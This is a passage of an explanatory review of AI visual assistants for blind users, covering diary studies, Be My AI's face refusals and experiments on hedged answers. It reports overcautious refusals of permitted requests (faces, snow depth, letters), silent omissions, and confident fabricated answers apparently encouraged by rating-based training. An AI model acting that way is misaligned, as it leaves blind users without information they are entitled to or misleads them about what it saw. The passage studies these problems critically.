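The researchers' remark about unreadable text suggests that the app often did badly on the 77, since questions about unreadable text should be among them. But the researchers also mention that problems with image quality cut some conversations short, so the app may sometimes have admitted that a photo was too poor. In an early report on the same study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this. They analyzed ten entries from each of six participants and took into account whether the app had abstained when it needed to. They counted 58 of 80 questions (72.5%) as answered correctly but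 did not say how many of the 58 were justified abstentions.

The boundary between the 549 and the 77 is uncertain. Three researchers agreed on their criteria using two participants' diaries, divided the rest, and had one researcher review all the labels. They do not report how often two of them would have labeled the same question differently, as experts and crowd workers often did with VizWiz photos.

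It is also unclear what kinds of questions the 77 were. The six types in the table above add up to 549, but the researchers' scheme has two more, requests for instructions and for advice. Their example of advice is "Will this supplement help me?", which a photo of the bottle can't answer. Some of the 77 may have been questions like this, where the right response is to say what the label lists and refer the user to a pharmacist, not to ask for a sharper photo.

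### The same study with an older kind of model

The team had run a similar diary study before these apps used vision-language models. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind or low-vision people an app that used a Microsoft captioning model that Seeing AI also used. Participants got one description per photo and could not ask questions. The app could detect text but not read it. The researchers analyzed 316 diary entries.

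| | Captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.76 of 5 | 4.13 of 5 |
| Trust | 2.43 of 4 | 3.76 of 5 (3.07 on a 4-point scale) |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 1.95 of 3 | 2.9 of 3 |

Satisfaction improved a lot, and both studies measured it on the same scale. The accuracy scores are harder to compare. In the earlier study, the researchers scored how well a description matched what a sighted person would see, so vague descriptions lost points. In the later study, they counted only false details. "A room with some furniture" might have scored 2 under the first method and 3 under the second. GPT-4o's descriptions were almost certainly better, but the difference between 1.95 and 2.9 probably overstates the improvement.

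Trust in the older app was low, but participants gave significantly higher trust ratings to descriptions that the sighted researchers scored as more accurate. Many participants could compare the descriptions with what they already knew. In 38 entries, 12% of the total, they photographed something familiar to test the app, and one man was disappointed when it missed the dishes in his own kitchen sink. Participants trusted the app more in these entries than in most others.

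Knowing the context also let people use poor descriptions. The app described a church pew as "a wood cabinet with a white device and a white device on it." The woman who had taken the photo worked out that the white things were sheets of sermon notes, and rated her trust in the description 3 out of 4.

Testing an app on familiar things is sensible, but it is a weaker test of a vision-language model. GPT-4o describes scenes well, so it would pass in most kitchens, and the user would learn little about how accurately it reads a dosage. The errors have also become harder to notice, because a wrong dosage sounds like any other dosage, whereas a listener can tell that a "white device" on a pew sounds wrong and try to work out what it is.

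The earlier study also shows how people interpret what an assistant leaves out. One participant wanted to enter a chapel only if it was empty. The description did not mention any people, so she concluded that it was. Captioning models often missed things, and this one could not indicate that it hadn't checked for people. A vision-language model that gives a one-sentence description can mislead in the same way, although the user can now ask directly whether anyone is there.

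### Nine behaviors for a visual assistant

From their results and earlier research, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviors that make up the "visual assistant" skill:

- describing things neutrally, without phrases such as "delicious-looking"
- agreeing with the user early on about the level of detail
- asking what the user wants to do, and reporting what is relevant to that
- explaining how to improve a photo, in directions that a blind person can follow
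- giving a best-effort answer with caveats instead of leaving out uncertain details
- supplementing the user's other senses and adapting to their situation
- warning the user when a photo shows private information
- stating how confident it is and what it can't tell
- handing off to a better source when it lacks the expertise

Several of these behaviors came directly from participants. One woman called it "manipulative" when the app described a scene as a "warm setting", and another wanted the app to admit when it couldn't be sure. The behavior on privacy would replace most of the refusals in the study. The researchers recommend that developers have the assistant alert users to sensitive content without blocking access to it. In their example, the assistant points out that an address is visible and explains how to move the camera to leave it out, unless the user wants it read.

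The list includes best-effort answers and admitting limits. Participants wanted both, but the researchers do not say which should take priority when they conflict. One woman, frustrated that the app would not tell her about emotion, gender or eye color, asked for "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". An estimate with a caveat does little harm when the question is a person's eye color. But a best-effort reading of a blurred dosage is a guess, and the caveat only helps if the user can act on it.

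A caveat doesn't help a blind user if it recommends a visual check, as the researchers' examples show. In one, the assistant is moderately confident that some fruits are ripe and suggests checking their softness and smell, which a blind person can do. In the other, it says that something appears to be a chocolate cake and advises the user to check the nutritional label for allergens. The user would probably have to read that label with the same app, which made the most errors on this kind of question.

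Be My AI has also been too cautious. In *Say It My Way*, it consistently avoided estimating sizes and distances, even when a man asked, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" He had already accepted that the answer would be a guess, so a rough figure with a caveat would have served him better than none. When people asked for advice about medication, the assistant referred them to professionals, which the researchers thought was right. A VisionPal user asked how much Tylenol she should take, but the early report does not include the app's reply.

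Nobody has yet tested an assistant that shows all nine behaviors, and training one could run into the problem the study uncovered. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o guessed so readily because developers train models on human ratings, which favor answers that sound helpful over admissions of doubt, but they did not test this explanation. They propose training on successful interactions between BLV people and human or AI assistants, along with the users' feedback. But if users' ratings decide which interactions were successful, the training data will include confident errors that nobody noticed, so someone who can see the photo would also have to check each answer. The early report warned that optimizing for satisfaction and trust could mislead or harm users.

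### How far the results apply

All the participants had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, and the researchers describe them as experts. Beginners might trust the app even more.

The study may also have changed how people behaved. The researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and participants knew that the team would see their photos. Some may have withheld their most private or serious questions, although 16.5% of entries contained sensitive content, such as medical and financial information or faces. Daily reminders may have prompted some unnecessary photos, and participants probably traveled more than usual because of the holiday season.

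Participants made between 5 and 62 entries each, and the four most active made 36% of all entries. One participant made 33 of the 105 entries without a completed survey. According to the early report, surveys were missing when people closed the app right after the description or when the connection failed, so the average ratings may leave out some of the worst experiences.

The version of GPT-4o that VisionPal used is now out of date, and OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027, and recommends a GPT-6 model in its place. Newer models probably read labels more accurately, but no published study appears to have repeated this scoring of everyday questions with one. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a three-week diary study with eight blind screen reader users, looked at a different task, using AI agents to operate desktop software. Newer models may still tend to answer unanswerable questions,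 since those that He and Chen tested attempted most of them when given no hint.

Fewer errors would not necessarily make users better at judging when to doubt an answer. The woman who stopped cross-checking did so because the app was usually right. A more accurate model would give her even less reason to check, so she would be less likely to catch the remaining errors.

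## Be My AI and refusals to describe people or private text

VisionPal gave GPT-4o no rules about private content, but the model still refused to read some letters and to describe some people. OpenAI began building such refusals into its image models in 2023, and blind testers of Be My AI were among the first to run into them.

### How Be My AI stopped describing faces

OpenAI's web page *Be My Eyes* introduced the new tool as an assistant with "the same level of context and understanding as a human volunteer". Be My Eyes employees began testing it in early February 2023, and nearly 200 blind or low-vision people used it between March and early August. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand and an early user, photographed the dispensers in a hotel bathroom and learned which one held shampoo. He also used it on a social media picture whose caption mentioned only a happy-looking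 blonde woman. The assistant told him that she was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror and wearing a dark blue shirt, and he could then ask about her shoes.

By July, the app had stopped telling Mosen about faces and said it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reported his disappointment and OpenAI's reasons. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, said the model could name mainly public figures. It recognized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other employees. Naming people could break the law in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need consent to use biometric information. OpenAI also worried that the model would make inappropriate remarks about a person's gender or emotional state. Agarwal said it might also make up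 a name for someone about to become famous.

Other companies set similar limits, but not consistently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss any picture of a person and deleted the upload, while Google's visual search tool, Lens, correctly named Altman. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces but suggested other search tools that could find the person. Microsoft's Seeing AI had recognized faces since 2017.

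By September, Be My AI had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. On September 18, Be My Eyes told users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that it shared their frustration. It was asking for basic descriptions of faces and people, not identification, which it said raised complicated legal issues. Without such descriptions, blind people could not easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Be My Eyes warned that the app might refuse to process some pictures of people altogether while the company looked for a solution with OpenAI.

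Blind users' reactions varied. Earlier that month, in a thread on AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple devices, people discussed the app's messages about offensive content, and one asked when the company would fix them. Another assumed the companies were avoiding controversy. He wanted a few things to be different but preferred to think about how much better the technology was than what came before.

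### What OpenAI trained the model to refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and the company's tests, came out a week after the Be My Eyes statement. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse three kinds of request about people in pictures:

- who a person is, or whether two photos show the same person
- sensitive traits, such as age or race
- "ungrounded inferences", meaning conclusions that the picture does not support, such as a person's personality type

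OpenAI had found that the model was about equally accurate at recognizing race, gender and age across demographic groups. The company still had it refuse most such requests, reasoning that equal accuracy does not rule out harm, which depends on how people use the answers. In OpenAI's own tests, the final model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone and never gave a correct name. It also refused every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped to allow more questions about people later, in low-risk situations.

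OpenAI also tested the style of the model's refusals, counting a refusal as correct only if it was short. For ungrounded inferences, further training raised the share of such refusals from 7.5% to 50%. OpenAI's example of a good reply to a question about someone's personality type was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A sighted user can look at the photo and guess that the rule concerns people, but a blind user may think the photo is at fault and retake it. Short refusals are therefore a poor target for a visual assistant unless they include the reason.

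As another safeguard, OpenAI ran pictures through OCR and scored the words for forbidden content, to stop people from getting around the rules by photographing a harmful request instead of typing it. But a blind person who photographs an abusive letter wants to know what it says, and such a filter may not distinguish text the user wants read from a request the user is making.

OpenAI left open whether visually impaired people should "receive special consideration" on such questions for the sake of accessibility, but said it was designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces and people without naming them.

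### What the app describes now

Later research suggests that Be My AI did become more open about people. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 users and on descriptions from participants and social media, found that the app conveyed people's age, gender and ethnicity and sometimes misinterpreted who they were. OpenAI had restricted this kind of description in 2023. But GPT-4o in the diary study still refused some questions about gender or eye color and answered others. An outsider can't tell from such replies whether a developer has relaxed a rule or the model is applying it unevenly.

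How strictly an assistant refuses still depends on the product. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* mentions wearables, such as Envision Glasses and Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, that can identify specific faces.

Be My AI can also leave out details without telling the user. One man in *Say It My Way*, the University of Maryland study of Be My AI, reported that the assistant had once left out parts of a picture as "inappropriate", when he wanted everything described neutrally. After that, he split his requests into smaller questions so that the assistant could not decide what to leave out. This single report doesn't show how often such omissions happen. But a silent omission is worse for the user than a refusal, because it gives them no reason to ask again or to ask somebody else.

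Be My AI did not accept a question with the first photo. It sent a general description, and the user could then ask about details. Six of the 11 participants objected to this, mainly because they had to sit through information they didn't want. The assistant also had to decide what to mention about a person before the user could explain who the person was. In 38 of the diary interactions, the user asked nothing after the first description, so a silent omission in it would have gone unchallenged.

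Be My Eyes relied on warnings instead of refusals for dangers to the user. In 2023 it told testers not to use the app to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street. Its terms of service state that Be My AI is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid", though about a tenth of the diary interactions in the Maryland study involved finding or orienting toward something. A user in 2023 could therefore get a reading of a prescription, which might injure them if it was wrong, and decide whether to trust it, but could not get a description of their own face.

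### Using an assistant to protect privacy

In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025), 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States described using AI to protect privacy, which the debate about refusals often treats as something an assistant threatens. Fourteen were totally blind and seven had some light perception. The researchers interviewed each of them for an hour between November 2024 and January 2025 and asked about six situations, including managing one's appearance, posting photos and handling other people's documents at work.

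One woman used to send photos of herself to her mother or a friend before posting them, in case a bra was hanging in the background, but now she asks an AI tool. She also asks it whether a child is visible, because she doesn't post pictures of her own children. A man had ChatGPT turn a photo taken outside his apartment into a cartoon for a friend's birthday, then used Be My AI to check that it did not show his apartment number. Another participant used to hand their phone to strangers to get directions and worry about what else the strangers might open, but no longer has to.

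Participants also used AI for pregnancy tests and mammograms, although they knew it could be wrong. Many preferred it to human help because they could take in the result alone before deciding whom to tell. They were more divided about money. Some let an AI tool read bills and receipts but not tax documents or credit cards, while others used one only when nobody could help. One man kept photos of expensive restaurants away from AI tools because he feared someone might use them to take away his disability benefits.

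All participants already used generative AI, so the study leaves out people who avoid these tools over privacy worries. The researchers also brought up the privacy situations themselves, and people may sound more careful in an interview about privacy than they usually are. The study still shows that some blind people make fairly detailed decisions about which pictures to share with which tool. Participants asked for more control, such as processing on the device, a guarantee that the company keeps nothing, and a way to hide sensitive details.

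### Who bears the risk

People who want fewer refusals argue that a blind person should get the information a sighted person gets by looking, and should decide which risks to take. OpenAI acknowledged that testers were asking for information that sighted people can get by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. People who want limits point out that the person in the picture has not agreed to be described, and that the user can't check a guess about a stranger's gender or ethnicity.

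The rule from the first section helps to show where they disagree. It counts only gains and losses that follow from the user getting or not getting an answer. A picture of another person requires an extra term, *t*, for the harm that an answer does to that person even if it is correct. Answering is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*X* − *t*, and the assistant should answer when

*p* > (*X* + *t* − *a*) / (*b* + *X*).

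If *t* is at least *a* + *b*, the threshold reaches 1, and the assistant should decline even when it is certain.

Suppose a user who can't check the answer asks whether a stranger is a man or a woman. In an invented scoring scheme, a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses *X* = 4, and no answer loses *a* = 0.5. Any answer, right or wrong, also loses *t*. The assistant should then answer when it is at least 70% sure if *t* = 0 and at least 90% sure if *t* = 1, and it should never answer if *t* = 1.5. Supporters of fewer refusals think that *t* is close to zero for anything a passer-by can see, and that *a* is larger than developers assume. Supporters of limits think that *t* is larger, and that *X* is high because the user can't catch the error.

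Users have the strongest right to decide for themselves when *t* is zero, because they then bear all of the risk. They know better than a developer how an error would affect them and whom else they could ask. They have no special authority over *t*, because it falls on someone else. Three common requests differ mainly in the size of *t*.

### Describe my own face

If the face is the user's own, nobody else's privacy is at stake. The remaining objection is that the model can't verify whose face it is, but a user who lies gets a description of somebody else's face, without a name. So the objection is only as strong as the case against describing strangers.

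Users can help by identifying themselves in the photo. A woman in *Say It My Way* told Be My AI that she was the one in the striped dress holding a white cane, then asked about her boots and earrings one by one to make sure she looked good. This worked because she already knew what she was wearing.

Biased guesses are also less of a problem here, since people know their own gender and ethnicity and would notice a mistake. They can't check their expression in a photo as easily. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* describes a 20-year-old blind man who used an AI model to choose pictures for a dating profile. Its descriptions of his hair color and expressions did not match his own idea of them, and he had no way to tell whether he or the model was wrong. He said that this can make a person feel insecure.

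Opinions cause a different problem. The same article reports on Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used the Be My Eyes app as a mirror while applying skin-care products. It told her that her face might be closer to what her culture considers beautiful if her jaw were less elongated. Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, worries that blind users will compare themselves with an AI's idea of a perfect version of them. Such a remark is neither right nor wrong, so the threshold rule can't be applied to it, and no photo could correct it.

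An assistant can describe someone's skin, hair and expression without rating their looks. When Be My AI refused such requests entirely in 2023, it withheld the facts along with the opinions. An app that answers everything is also wrong to volunteer opinions. If a user asks whether an outfit or a photo looks good, the assistant can give an opinion and say that other people might judge differently.

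### Describe a stranger

A sighted person on a train can see that a man has grey hair and a red coat, but not his name, so giving blind users the same information would mean describing strangers without naming them. Be My Eyes accepted this distinction in 2023 when it asked for description without identification. Naming strangers could also seriously harm them, since a name can lead to an address. Helping a user recognize friends is different, because friends can agree to it.

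The comparison supports describing clothing, hair or what someone is doing, but it isn't exact, because a photo, unlike a glance, leaves a record. Under Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy*, the company records and stores photos and Be My AI queries, partly to improve its services and create new ones. Refusing to describe a photo does not delete it. If the danger is storage, processing the photo on the device or deleting it afterward would protect the stranger better, and the user would still get the description.

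Gender and ethnicity are harder. Sighted people also misjudge these, but they see the evidence, while a blind user hears only the assistant's conclusion and might address someone wrongly because of it. But several people interviewed by Sharma and colleagues found descriptions less useful when an assistant avoided race, gender or skin tone. A reasonable compromise is to describe what is visible, such as a beard, long hair or skin tone, and leave the category to the user. This is less convenient for the user, and it isn't free of bias, because a model chooses which features to mention.

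The rule against ungrounded inferences has the same problem. One of OpenAI's examples was the question "what job does she have?", which usually can't be answered from a photo. But a blind customer in a shop may need to know whether the person in front of them is an employee, and a uniform with a name badge is good evidence. The assistant should report the uniform and let the customer draw the conclusion. A model that refuses all questions about jobs withholds this useful information along with stereotyped guesses.

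Describing people can even protect them. The mother who asked whether a child was in her photo wanted to keep any child's picture off social media. An assistant that blurred or ignored everyone could not have helped her.

Strangers may appear in fewer photos than the debate suggests. Participants in the Maryland study were alone in about two thirds of their diary interactions, among familiar people in 17% and among strangers in 11%. The study had only 11 participants and recorded who was nearby, not who was in the picture. Even so, a developer who restricts every description of a person also restricts many descriptions of users and their families.

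### Read my own letter

The case for refusing is weakest for a letter, because a sighted person holding it can read it without help. Refusing to read it aloud protects it only from people who can't see. Sharma and colleagues interviewed blind professionals whose jobs can require them to read other people's documents and keep them confidential. A refusal based on the topic of the text would stop them from doing work that a sighted colleague does without asking anyone.

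Be My AI's users photograph private material. The Maryland researchers had to redact 43 pictures or texts from their published dataset and left out ten interactions at participants' request. A refusal may send the user to one of the app's volunteers instead, which adds a small risk that the volunteer will share the call. In *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026), Be My Eyes responded to concerns that some volunteers had shared videos of their calls on social media, and said this happened in less than 0.002% of calls.

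An assistant can hide part of a page instead of refusing to read all of it. Stony Brook University's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) introduces FiG-Priv, which conceals only high-risk personal information in a photo and leaves the rest usable. The assistant could then read the amount due on a bill while the account number stayed hidden. This could protect users who capture private details by accident, but only from parties that receive the photo after the details are hidden. Users sometimes need the hidden details, such as an account number when calling the bank, so they should be able to turn the concealment off.

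Misreading dates and account numbers is a separate danger. To avoid it, the assistant should abstain when it can't read the text reliably, rather than refuse as a matter of policy. If the amount due is out of focus, it should say so and read the rest of the letter.

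## Experiments on telling users that an answer may be wrong

When an assistant reads a letter aloud and warns that one line is out of focus, the warning helps only if the user doubts that line and still believes the rest. A warning fails if people ignore it or if it makes them doubt everything. General distrust reduces the number of errors people believe, but it also makes them reject right answers. To distinguish general distrust from calibrated trust, researchers have to measure belief in right answers as well as wrong ones. Only one of the experiments described here recruited blind people, and it took place years before conversational assistants.

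### Inventing details to make sense of a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first observed six blind Twitter users, two with minimal light perception. They gave the participants 14 real tweets, each with a picture and a caption written by Microsoft's software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. Participants knew that software had written the captions and that some would be wrong. The researchers had also explained the phrases that showed how confident the software was.

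One tweet, from Hillary Clinton, rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd, but the caption began with a low-confidence warning and then described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman supposed that the man was old and that the tweet was about what older people can still do. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but she said she would probably have shared this one. Another hedged caption wrongly described a tennis racquet in a New York Times picture about gay people in Italy, which showed two copies of the statue of David. One man concluded that the picture showed a tennis player who might be gay, and another expected the article to explain the racquet.

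All three participants had heard a general warning and a hedge on the caption, but they still looked for an explanation that would make the caption true. One said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference". Participants noticed the hedges, but some found them funny, and one man called the confidence levels the least useful thing he heard.

Participants underestimated how wrong a caption could be. One man was prepared for the racquet in a caption to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball, but the picture contained nothing similar. People can learn from a hedge that there may be an error, but not how large it may be. Someone who hears that a bottle is probably shampoo may be ready for it to be conditioner, but not drain cleaner.

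### Stressing the chance of being wrong

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Everyone read the same ten tweets and captions, with a warning that the captions might be inaccurate. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of expressing the software's confidence. For a caption with 80% confidence, the key phrases were:

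| | Stressing the chance of being right | Stressing the chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As a number | "an 80% chance" | "a 20% chance I'm wrong" |
| In words | "really confident" | "a small chance I could be wrong" |

Four tweets had captions that fitted the text well, four had captions that fitted it badly, and two were in between. When a caption fitted badly, people who were told about the chance of error trusted it less than people who weren't (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When a caption fitted well, both groups trusted it equally, and those told about the chance of error found it slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Stating the chance in numbers worked as well as stating it in words. Overall trust in the captions was about the same in every group (3.9 out of 5 on average).

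Wording that stressed the chance of error lowered trust in the four captions that fitted their tweets badly. All four were at least partly wrong, so the lower trust was appropriate, but the researchers had sorted the captions by fit, not accuracy. The wording did not lower trust in captions that fitted well, even though at least one of these was also wrong. It described a bear swimming, which suited a tweet inviting people to share wildlife photos, but the photo showed two otters. The wording seems to have encouraged people to rely on their own expectations. That helps when a caption describes a skateboarder in a political tweet, but not when it gives the wrong dosage for a pill bottle, because a wrong dosage fits as well as the right one.

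The effects were also small, and the statistical tests seem to have treated several ratings by one person as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Wording can't correct a bad confidence estimate. The software assigned 98% confidence to a caption that mistook an alligator on a golf course for a horse, and the version meant to stress the chance of error in words began, "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

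### Judging an answer with the picture hidden

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) hid the picture from participants, who were not recruited for being blind, to put them in a position similar to that of blind users. Participants saw a question, a vision-language model's answer and the model's explanation, and judged whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to judge. Half of the answers were wrong, which participants didn't know. The 30 participants in each condition judged ten answers each. They gained ten cents for a correct judgment and lost ten for an incorrect one, so random guessing would earn nothing on average.

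Some participants also saw a score for the explanation, which the researchers calculated by multiplying two measures, visual fidelity and contrastiveness. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, answered them, and took the share of "yes" answers. For contrastiveness, another model estimated how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. In one example, the model answered that a photo of a building with a clock showed noon. Half of the details in its explanation checked out, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon", the right answer, with 0.72. Dividing 0.98 by the total for all four options gives a contrastiveness of 0.57, so the combined score was about 0.29.

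The researchers gave another group random scores so they could separate the effect of a useful score from the effect of any score at all. The table shows how often participants believed the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. The percentages for right answers are calculated from the rates the researchers report.

| | Believed wrong answers | Believed right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 60.7% | 78.7% |
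| Explanation and a random score | 50.7% | 69.3% |
| Explanation and the combined score | 45.3% | 81.3% |

The random score only made people more distrustful in general, lowering belief in wrong and right answers by about the same amount. The combined score lowered belief in wrong answers by 15 points and slightly raised belief in right ones. The random score would have looked like a success if only belief in wrong answers had been measured, because it achieved about two thirds of the combined score's reduction. Experiments that report only how many errors people stopped believing can't rule out general distrust as the explanation.

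Making users less likely to believe both right and wrong answers can still be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Suppose that 26 of 100 answers contain something false, as in the diary study of VisionPal, and that people believe answers at the rates in the table. A random score would stop them believing about 2.6 wrong answers and about 6.9 right ones. With the first section's invented losses for an allergen, and a user who can easily ask someone else, this prevents about 51 points of loss and adds about 10. For the color of a wall, it prevents about 1 point and adds about 10. The combined score helps in both cases.

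He and colleagues repeated the test on 100 questions from VizWiz. Showing visual fidelity as a number reduced belief in wrong answers from 55.3% to 44.7%, while belief in right answers changed little, from 75.3% to 73.3%. A list of the details GPT-4o had and had not confirmed worked better, reducing belief in wrong answers to 42.0% and raising belief in right ones to 78.7%. The list also shows which part of the answer to doubt, as one of Alharbi's participants had wanted.

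In a supplementary study, participants saw the information in stages. With the answer alone, participants in one group said they were unsure 65% of the time. After reading the explanation, they were unsure only 19% of the time, but the share of their definite judgments that were correct did not rise (67% before, 63% after). Many assistants describe the picture when they answer, and the description may also reduce doubt without improving judgment when users can't compare it with the picture.

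Participants in this experiment could not see the picture, so its results should apply to blind users better than most. Two features of the design make the scores look more useful than they might be in an assistant. First, GPT-4o checked answers from LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model. When the researchers scored GPT-4o's own answers to VizWiz questions, the visual fidelity scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They attribute this mostly to VizWiz's reference answers. Of 20 high-scoring GPT-4o answers marked wrong, 12 were valid, such as "downtown Toronto" for a photo whose reference answer was "tall buildings". Second, the researchers removed the questions that most crowd workers had called unanswerable, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores identify fabricated answers to those questions.

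### Hedges on the wrong answers and hedges on the right ones

An assistant's hedges can only produce calibrated trust if they appear mostly in wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a puzzle in which a human helper sees a target pattern and tells an AI worker which pieces to place. The worker sees the pieces but not the target, and the helper can't see what the worker has done. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom watched recordings of GPT-4.1 doing this task. For each move, they took the helper's position and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

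| What participants received | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model itself was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

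Participants who read the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description lowered belief only in wrong moves, because participants knew which piece they had asked for and could compare it with the description. Similarly, a blind person looking for a particular can of soup could check an assistant's detailed description of the label against the soup they want. The description would not help someone who has no idea what is in the can.

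Adding hedges to wrong moves made participants about as good at spotting errors as those who could see the board, but the researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place the hedges. The more realistic version placed them using GPT-4.1's own reported uncertainty. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% among all moves. The effect was close to a general increase in distrust. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell by 18 points for right moves and by 7 for wrong ones, although neither change was statistically reliable. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Acceptance of wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, when they had no hedge, possibly because participants took the missing hedge as reassurance.

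In separate tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Poelitz and colleagues made the other pieces on the board more like the intended one. Each step cut accuracy by 12 to 25 points but raised the model's uncertainty only about a fifth as much as vaguer instructions did. When the pieces appeared as pictures, replacing distinct pieces with look-alikes changed the model's first choice on 38% of turns, and about four fifths of those changes were to a look-alike. The model's confidence in its first choice fell only slightly, by about the same amount whether or not the choice changed. A model that did the same with two nearly identical medicine boxes could name the wrong one to a blind user without expressing doubt.

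The participants were reacting to recordings, so rejecting a move had no consequences for them. A live helper who has to stop and question every second move might start ignoring the hedges.

### "I'm not sure, but" when users can search the web

Participants could check the answers in the best-known experiment on hedged wording. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, with links to sources. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the last, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".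 The researchers placed the hedges at random, on both right and wrong answers.

| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in the AI's answer (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, raising accuracy by nine points. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so doubting right and wrong answers equally would have left accuracy unchanged. People must therefore have doubted the wrong answers more, and in an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to less over-reliance on them. Even so, people with no AI did slightly better than any group that had one, as one might expect with so many wrong answers.

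The hedges were random, so participants must have learned which answers were wrong some other way. Participants in the group with first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Thirteen people who saw hedges wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search, and eleven wrote that they had opened its links. The hedges prompted participants to check, and by checking they learned which answers to reject. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that hedging does not improve accuracy. That holds when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but not when comparing groups.

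A blind person can also search the web, so the finding may carry over when they ask about a drug's side effects. It probably doesn't when they ask what is printed on the bottle in their hand, because no website shows that bottle. Without a source to check, a randomly placed hedge would more likely lower belief in all answers, as the random score did in *Believing without Seeing*. Hedges would still reduce trust in one way, since people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5), although they rated its trustworthiness about the same.

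Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance because of this experiment. It adds that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that developers should test them with a system's actual users. For a visual assistant, those users are people who can't see the photo.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean almost the same thing, but their rates differed by 28 points. These figures reflect the phrase alone, so they show how to raise or lower belief in answers, but not how to lower it only for wrong ones. They are also far more extreme than the results of Kim and colleagues,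 whose participants still agreed with 73% of answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers came with a paragraph of explanation and links, which may have weakened the effect of the hedge.

### What "I don't know" does to belief in the other answers

An assistant that sometimes abstains might gain trust in the answers it does give, since users may conclude that it answers only when it knows. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people in the United States. Each person rated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were fabricated. Some groups saw refusals with no explanation, and others read that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information.

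Refusals, at either frequency, did not change how much participants believed the other answers. Participants rated true answers about 0.8 points out of 5 more accurate than fabricated ones, whether or not the AI ever refused. Their response to refusals was reasonable, because half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and a refusal did not indicate that the AI was being careful.

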